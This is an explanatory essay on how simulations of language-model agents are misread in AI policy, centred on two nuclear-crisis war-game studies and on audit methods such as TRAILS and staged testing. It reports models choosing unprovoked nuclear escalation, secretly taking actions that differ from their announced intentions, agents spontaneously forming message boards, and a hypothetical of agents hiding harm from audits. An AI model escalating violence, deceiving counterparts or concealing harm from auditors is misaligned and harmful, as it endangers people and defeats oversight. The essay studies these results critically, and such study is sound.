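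Making each agent a hundred times less likely to start a group incident may not make such incidents a hundred times rarer. Suppose each agent independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board. The chance that a board appears is 1% in a test with 100 agents and 95% in a run with 30,000. If safeguards cut each agent's chance to one in a million, the chance of a board appearing among 30,000 agents falls to 3%, but with three million agents in use it is 95% again.

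These figures are invented, and a board in production would matter only if other agents could find it. But the calculation shows how Hammond and colleagues could be right that a failure was possible even if a developer never saw it in tests. To predict how often such boards would appear, OpenAI would have needed to know how often a single agent starts one, how many agents share a service, and how many of the agents that find a board join it.

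## Common errors when simulations inform AI policy, and how to avoid them

The findings cited in a policy debate can differ considerably from those in the original simulation study. Simulated military crises are a useful example because two studies describe their methods in detail and several news outlets reported on the second.

### Two simulated crises

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight language-model agents govern eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. In each run, all eight agents used the same model. Each day, every agent wrote its private reasoning and then chose from 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear attack. A separate model described the consequences, and the agents read that description before their next move. Runs started with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident,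 and each model played each version ten times.

Every action had a score: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear weapons. These are the averages for the version with no initial incident:

| Model | Escalation score per nation per day | Violent actions per run | Nuclear actions per run | Nuclear share of all actions |
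|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 11.4 | 1.2 | 0.21% |
| Claude 2 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.4 | 6.0 | 0.4 | 0.20% |
| GPT-4 Base | 19.1 | 16.3 | 20.4 | 7.08% |

GPT-4 Base is a version without safety training, which Rivera and colleagues call unrepresentative of deployed models.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated nuclear crises between two rival powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. Every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which had a value of 1,000 on a scale the models couldn't see. Occasionally an accident rule replaced a side's choice with a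 more extreme one, and only that side knew it was an accident.

Payne reports percentages, which convert to these counts if each side of a game counts separately:

| Highest level reached, at least | Claude (of 14) | Gemini (of 14) | GPT-5.2 (of 14) | All sides (of 42) | Games (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 14 | 14 | 13 | 41 | 21 |
| Tactical nuclear use | 12 | 11 | 9 | 32 | 20 |
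| Threat of strategic strikes | 9 | 4 | 5 | 18 | 16 |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Up to 3 |

### Reading a simulated percentage as a forecast

The 20 games out of 21 were reported as "95%", a figure that was then used to mean different things. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* gave the count correctly. Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) turned a share of games into a share of the time. The models made about 658 moves, and Payne counts 268 nuclear-level moves that had an observable response. Even if every game's last moves were also nuclear, the total would be less than half of all moves, and it includes alerts and threats as well as actual use.

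King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the 95% figure to signalling, but it also quotes Payne as saying that tactical weapons were used in 95% of games. Both statements are correct because the two counts happen to match. Both sides signalled in 20 games, and at least one side used tactical weapons in 20 games.

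The choice of denominator also matters in the older study. GPT-3.5's nuclear actions were only 0.21% of its total, but there was more than one per simulated fortnight. Llama 2 had almost the same percentage but a third as many nuclear actions, because it took fewer actions of every kind. This also gave it the lowest escalation score in the table, below GPT-4, which never attacked anyone. Rivera and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's score rose "by 256%", from 10.15 to 26.02, but the correct figure is 156%.

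The chance that an AI leader starts a nuclear war is the chance of a crisis, times the chance that an AI is in command, times the chance that it then uses the weapons. Payne's games concern only the last of these, in an invented crisis, so even a correctly quoted 95% is not a forecast. Payne himself told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

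The remedy is to report a count together with the situation the simulation started from. For example, in 20 of 21 invented nuclear crises, at least one of two AI leaders used a tactical weapon. Anyone making a forecast should choose a quantity that can be checked later, as OpenAI did with misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations.

### Dropping the conditions

The Tom's Hardware headline adds that the chatbots "launched strategic strikes three times". Only Gemini chose to launch a strategic strike. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in another, and the accident rule raised both to all-out war. Payne explains this several times. But he also writes in three footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose strategic nuclear war, and in his conclusion he describes it as willing to use strategic weapons, so a reader who copied one of those sentences would repeat the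 headline's error.

GPT-5.2's behaviour also depended on deadlines. It used tactical weapons on one of six occasions in games without a deadline and on all eight in games with one. If the occasions were independent, a split that lopsided would arise by chance about 0.3% of the time. Calling GPT-5.2 either cautious or hawkish therefore leaves out the effect of the deadline. The announcement from King's College London included this effect and sensibly concluded that testing a model in a single scenario may not be enough.

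But the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so the difference could come from something else in those stories. Payne acknowledges this, and argues that each model behaved too consistently across scenarios for the stories to explain it. Running every scenario with and without a deadline would test this directly. With seven scenarios and 20 runs of each version, GPT-5.2 and Claude would play 280 games. Payne's 21 games produced about 780,000 words, so 280 games would produce about 10 million, which is affordable.

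The role assigned to each model is another condition that is easy to leave out when describing results. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman" and quotes three passages to show how it used unpredictability as a strategy. According to its footnote, the first passage comes from a game that Claude played against itself, in the role of a leader whom the prompt described as unpredictable. Some of the "personality" therefore came from the assigned role, and swapping the roles between models would show how much.

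A condition that changes the result should be in the same sentence as the result. If it appears only in a later limitations section, people who quote the result will leave it out.

### Treating a chosen share as an estimate

Rivera and colleagues found escalation even in the version they call neutral, which has no initial incident. But they made some of the nations dissatisfied with the existing order. One wants more territory, and another wants its historic borders back by any available means, including war. The share of such nations is an input, like the share of hostile agents in a simulated market, so the result doesn't show what AI agents would do in a peaceful world. Rivera and colleagues say that these goals can conflict from the start, and that they did not sufficiently study agents without conflicting goals.

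Payne's accident rule is an input of the same kind. Accidents happened in 86% of his games, which averaged about 31 moves, so the chance of an accident was roughly 6% per move. At 1% per move, only about 27% of games would have had an accident, and the two wars that GPT-5.2 did not choose would probably not have happened. Anyone who quotes the result of three strategic wars in 21 games should say that the accident rate was a setting of the simulation, not a real-world estimate.

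Researchers can avoid this by reporting the outcome at several values of the input and saying which values they chose for convenience. A reader with better information about the input's real value can then find the relevant result. If nobody has measured the real value, researchers should report the result as a range.

### Calling a result robust within one structure

Together, the two studies varied the model, scenario, opponent, prompt and scoring scale, which is more than most studies vary. But in every game, an AI was in command and no human could overrule it.

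Militaries are mainly interested in using AI for decision support, but the models in Payne's games make the decisions themselves. Axios cited these games to suggest that decision-support systems may favour rapid escalation under pressure. They may, but the effect of their advice would also depend on how often officials followed it. Suppose an AI adviser recommends nuclear use in 20% of crises. If officials accept one such recommendation in a hundred, the advice leads to nuclear use in 0.2% of crises. If they accept half, the figure is 10%. The games are equivalent to an acceptance rate of 100%. Rivera and colleagues warn that officials might come to follow AI advice with little deliberation, in which case the games would be closer to reality than they look.

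The order of moves is also fixed. The sides in Payne's simulation always move simultaneously, because he wanted them to predict each other rather than just react. Leaders in a real crisis both predict their opponents' moves and react to them.

To call a finding robust in general, researchers would also need to vary the simulation's structure, for example by putting a human or a second model between the AI and the decision, letting one side see the other's move first, or adding an ally. Until they do, they can accurately say only that the finding is robust across seven scenarios.

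### Reading zero as safety

GPT-4 and Claude 2 took no nuclear action in any of their runs, and Rivera and colleagues give the rate as 0.00 ± 0.00%. The interval has no width because they calculated it from the spread between runs, and all ten runs had a rate of zero. After ten runs without a nuclear action, the true chance of one in a run could still be as high as 26%. Pooling all 30 runs lowers this upper bound to about 10%, by the 3/n rule.

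Payne writes of Claude's "bright red line against total war". Claude never reached all-out war in 13 games, but that result is compatible with a chance of all-out war of up to about 20% per game.

Treating moves from the same game as independent can also make a model look worse than it is. Payne's models never chose any of the eight options for making a concession in 658 moves. If the moves were independent, the true rate of concessions would be below 0.5%. But moves in the same game depend on each other, and there were only 21 games, so the models might still concede something in up to 13% of games.

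Researchers should decide before they start which rate would be unacceptable, and plan enough runs to detect it. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 games without an event. For some purposes, Rivera and colleagues propose stopping a game just before a possible escalation and rerunning that one decision many times. A full run of their simulation contains 112 daily decisions, so 300 reruns of a single decision take less computation than three full runs. This gives a good estimate for the chosen moment, but researchers have to know which moments are dangerous.

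### Applying old results to new models

Treating a simulation result about particular models as a fact about all of a developer's models can mislead officials. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 were the least inclined to escalate of the models tested. In Payne's results two years later, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, from the same developers, both used tactical weapons in most of their games.

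These results also don't show that the companies' models have become more aggressive, because both the models and the games changed between the studies, and we can't tell which change made the difference. Payne's games are all nuclear crises between two hostile powers, while Rivera and colleagues' agents could spend a fortnight negotiating trade deals. Some traits may persist across model generations, as Payne sees strong parallels between his models and the previous generation, which he had tested on the Prisoner's Dilemma. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, from the same company, behaved very differently in the same game.

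Rivera and colleagues published their code and data, so anyone can run the same game with a new model. Doing this with every major release would distinguish between the two explanations. Policy writers who cite a simulation should give the exact model version and the date. Once operators have moved to a new model, they should treat the finding as out of date until someone repeats the test.

### How seldom anyone validates

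These errors would do less damage if researchers routinely compared simulations with the real world. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed simulations with language-model agents in *Validation is the Central Challenge for Generative Social Simulation* (2026). They found that many studies rely only on subjective judgements of whether the agents seem believable, and that even the most rigorous validation does not adequately show that a simulation is fit for its purpose. They expect language models to worsen the old problems of agent-based modelling, partly because nobody can inspect the agents' decision rules. In a 2026 position paper, Puelma Touzel and colleagues called for researchers to close this validation gap.

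Ye and colleagues write that few simulation studies test whether an outcome is robust to reasonable changes in the prompt, the agents' memory or the interaction protocol. But researchers already use such simulations to evaluate platform rules, public-health measures and responses to epidemics.

All three papers are about simulated people. Simulations of AI systems have one advantage, because operators keep logs of what their agents do and could compare the simulation with those logs. But the logs are mostly private, and there are none for a nuclear crisis.

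### Matching the audit to the claim

It would be unreasonable to demand full validation of every simulation, and Ye and colleagues don't. They want the strength of the checks to depend on the claim. This is how their three levels would apply to the crisis games:

| Type of claim | Example | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | A language model may launch a nuclear attack that nobody provoked | More than one prompt, seed and model |
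| Mechanism | Deadlines make GPT-5.2 escalate | Also vary whatever else might explain it, such as the scenario, roles, memory and order of moves |
| Policy | Removing deadlines from prompts would make AI advisers safer | The broadest and most precise checks |

Simulations need even more checking when the stakes are high or the agents can act freely. Artefacts are easier to miss in a simulated town where agents can say anything than in a game with two possible moves.

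Ye and colleagues drew up a checklist, TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations), to help researchers choose what to vary. One half covers the design of the simulation: the model, the agents' goals and character, their reasoning, their memory, the interaction protocol, the intervention being tested, the environment, and the size and make-up of the population. The other half covers how the program presents the same design to the model, including the layout, the wording, the order of instructions and the format of the history. They advise first varying whatever the claimed mechanism depends on, trying more than two alternatives, and using several model families before making claims about "LLM agents" in general.

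The checklist leaves out the outcome measure, which Ye and colleagues assign to a later stage of evaluation. The measure probably belongs in any audit, because it can change which model looks safer. In the crisis games, GPT-4 looks more dangerous than Llama 2 on the escalation score but much safer on violent actions.

A form called the Social Simulation Audit Card then takes the researcher through five steps. For Payne's deadline finding, they might go like this:

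1. State the claim. GPT-5.2 uses tactical nuclear weapons more often when it faces a deadline.
2. List the choices that could affect it, and sort them. The length of the deadline and the side GPT-5.2 plays are real features of a crisis, so they are relevant to the claim. The layout of the prompt isn't.
3. Register the variations in advance, along with what would count as the claim surviving. It might have to hold in every scenario, by at least 20 percentage points.
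4. Run the variations and report how much the result changed.
5. Limit the claim to what survived.

The card has four verdicts. A claim is *robust* if it holds up under testing and *scope-limited* if it holds only under some relevant conditions. In Ye and colleagues' simulated social network, for example, agents interacted mostly with their own side only when enough like-minded agents were linked at the start. A claim is *implementation-sensitive* if it depends on something that should be irrelevant, such as the layout of a persona. It is *inconclusive* if the evidence doesn't support any of the other verdicts. Payne's deadline claim is inconclusive for now because the deadlines and scenarios varied together.

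When the agents stand for deployed AI systems, the layout of an operator's prompt becomes a relevant condition in the step 2 sorting, so a result that depends on it is only scope-limited.

Audits can also be fragile, so one audit isn't enough to declare a factor harmless. In the position paper, Ye and colleagues found that showing GPT-5.2 agents more posts strengthened the echo chamber, while changing how often the agents were active made no significant difference. In their later paper on the same kind of network, activity made a significant difference and the number of posts did not. Both audits used 30 runs per setting. The statistical tests changed between the papers, and other settings may have too, so the reason for the reversal is unclear.

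Some researchers object that audits like these are too expensive for small laboratories. Ye and colleagues reply that a modest claim needs only a small audit, and that even listing what nobody tested helps, because other groups can then test it. A more basic objection is that language models aren't people, so their behaviour isn't evidence about human society, however robust the results are. Ye and colleagues partly accept this. They argue that a claim that survives the audit deserves more weight than one that doesn't, but less than one from a study of people. The objection is much weaker when the simulation is about AI agents.

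### Questioning the question, and fixing the rules early

An audit of this kind takes the claim as given. *Sensitivity auditing*, which Andrea Saltelli and colleagues developed for models used in policy, also examines why a model was built and what it leaves out. The auditor looks for unstated assumptions and checks whether the modelers exaggerated or played down the uncertainty to suit an argument, whether outsiders can inspect the work, and whether the model answers the right question.

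For the crisis games, this last check may be the most useful. A defence ministry needs to know whether officials with AI advice decide better or worse than officials without it, not whether an AI leader would use nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues came somewhat closer to testing this in 2024. Payne reports that they compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and that the models were significantly more aggressive. But that still compares an AI alone with people alone. The ministry needs an experiment that gives the same crisis to two groups of officials, one with the AI and one without.

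Researchers can also fix in advance what they may claim, as Magistrali and Shani fixed their forecasts of attacks. AgentCity, a proposed system of institutions for economies of AI agents, requires researchers to limit their claims if the baseline, meaning the runs without the new institutions, differs from what earlier work found. Suppose earlier studies found a harm rate of 20%, and the new baseline is 60%. An institution that reduces it to 30% looks very effective, but it may only have repaired a defect in the new simulation. A drawback of the rule is that it treats the earlier work as the standard, and that work may be wrong or may have used older models. A difference from earlier findings is a reason to investigate before claiming anything.

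### Staged tests and safety factors

The first real deployment will differ from the simulation, even if the audit was good. The Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends testing in stages. A system might go from a simulation to a closed environment with real tools, then to a small supervised pilot, and only then to general use. Each stage exposes more people to possible harm, and the operator continues only if the previous stage gave no reason to stop. This way, the operator finds errors in the simulation while they can still do little harm.

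A pilot is good at finding failures that single agents cause. If 3,000 independent transactions pass without harm, the harm rate is probably below 0.1%. A pilot is much worse at finding failures that arise only when many agents interact, like the message board in the Hugging Face incident. The stages should therefore increase the number of agents that can affect each other, as well as the number of customers.

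The institute also borrows the *safety factor* from engineering. An engineer who expects a bridge to carry 10 tonnes might build it to carry 30. If a market tipped at 20% hostile agents in simulation, a limit of 10% gives a safety factor of 2.

A safety factor of two is probably too small. In Passaro and colleagues' networks, moving the attackers from random positions to the best-connected ones cut the median threshold by a factor of six. OpenAI's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. Engineers base their safety factors on long experience of how far off their calculations tend to be, but hardly anyone has recorded these errors for simulations of AI agents.

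A safety factor also helps only if the regulator knows which direction is safe. In the SWARM simulation, the strictest freeze rule looked the most cautious but led to the most toxicity, so a regulator who tightened the rule to add a safety margin could make the outcome worse.

### What an unvalidated model can do

Many modellers would say that these requirements are too strict. Joshua Epstein's 2008 essay *Why Model?* gives sixteen reasons other than prediction for building a model. One of his examples is plate tectonics, which explains earthquakes without predicting when the next one will strike. He also points out that anyone who imagines how a policy will turn out is already using an implicit model, whose assumptions nobody can check until someone writes them down.

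The crisis games are useful for finding counterexamples to general claims. In Rivera and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 chose a nuclear attack on its own in runs where nobody had attacked anyone. That is enough to refute the claim that safety training would stop a chatbot from ever doing so, even though the nations were invented. Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and warn against extrapolating from it. Payne also describes his scenarios as deliberately artificial. He hopes that such games will become a tool for studying real crises, but says that this depends on calibrating the models against what is known about human reasoning.

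Simulations can also help to choose a policy when nobody can say which future is likely. In *robust decision making*, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, analysts don't look for the best policy in the most probable future. They run each policy through many possible futures and calculate its *regret*, which is how much worse it does in each future than the best policy for that future. Then they look for a policy whose regret is tolerable everywhere, find the futures in which it does worst, and try to improve it. Here is an invented example, where the numbers are the total cost of harm and enforcement:

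| Rule | Few hostile agents | Many that never adapt | Many that adapt | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | 60 | 80 | 35 |
| Strict freezes | 35 | 30 | 75 | 30 |
| Random audits | 20 | 35 | 45 | 10 |

Audits are the best choice in only one of the three futures, but they are close to the best in the other two. A regulator could choose them without estimating how many agents are hostile, which avoids two of the errors above.

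The comparison still depends on how accurately the simulation models the effects of the rules. If audits also taught agents to hide the harm they do, and this added 40 to the cost of audits in every future, audits would have the highest maximum regret of the three rules, at 50, and strict freezes would have the lowest, at 25. Running more futures through the same simulation would never reveal this, because all of them would leave out the hiding.

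The defence covers claims that something can happen and comparisons that hold under every plausible account of how a rule works, but not estimates of how often a failure will occur or how much a rule will reduce it. Even a demonstration that something can happen should list the assumptions it required, because a modeller who is free to choose every assumption can make almost anything happen in a simulation.

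Rivera and colleagues recommend that governments hold off on using language models for high-stakes military decisions until there is more research. This recommendation can be defended, although it rests on a proof of concept and so seems to break the rule that policy claims need the strongest evidence. A mistake could start a war, while the decision to wait can be reversed, so showing that the failure is possible is a fair reason to ask those who favor deployment for evidence. A ministry would need far more than the same ten runs to show that the models are safe enough to deploy.
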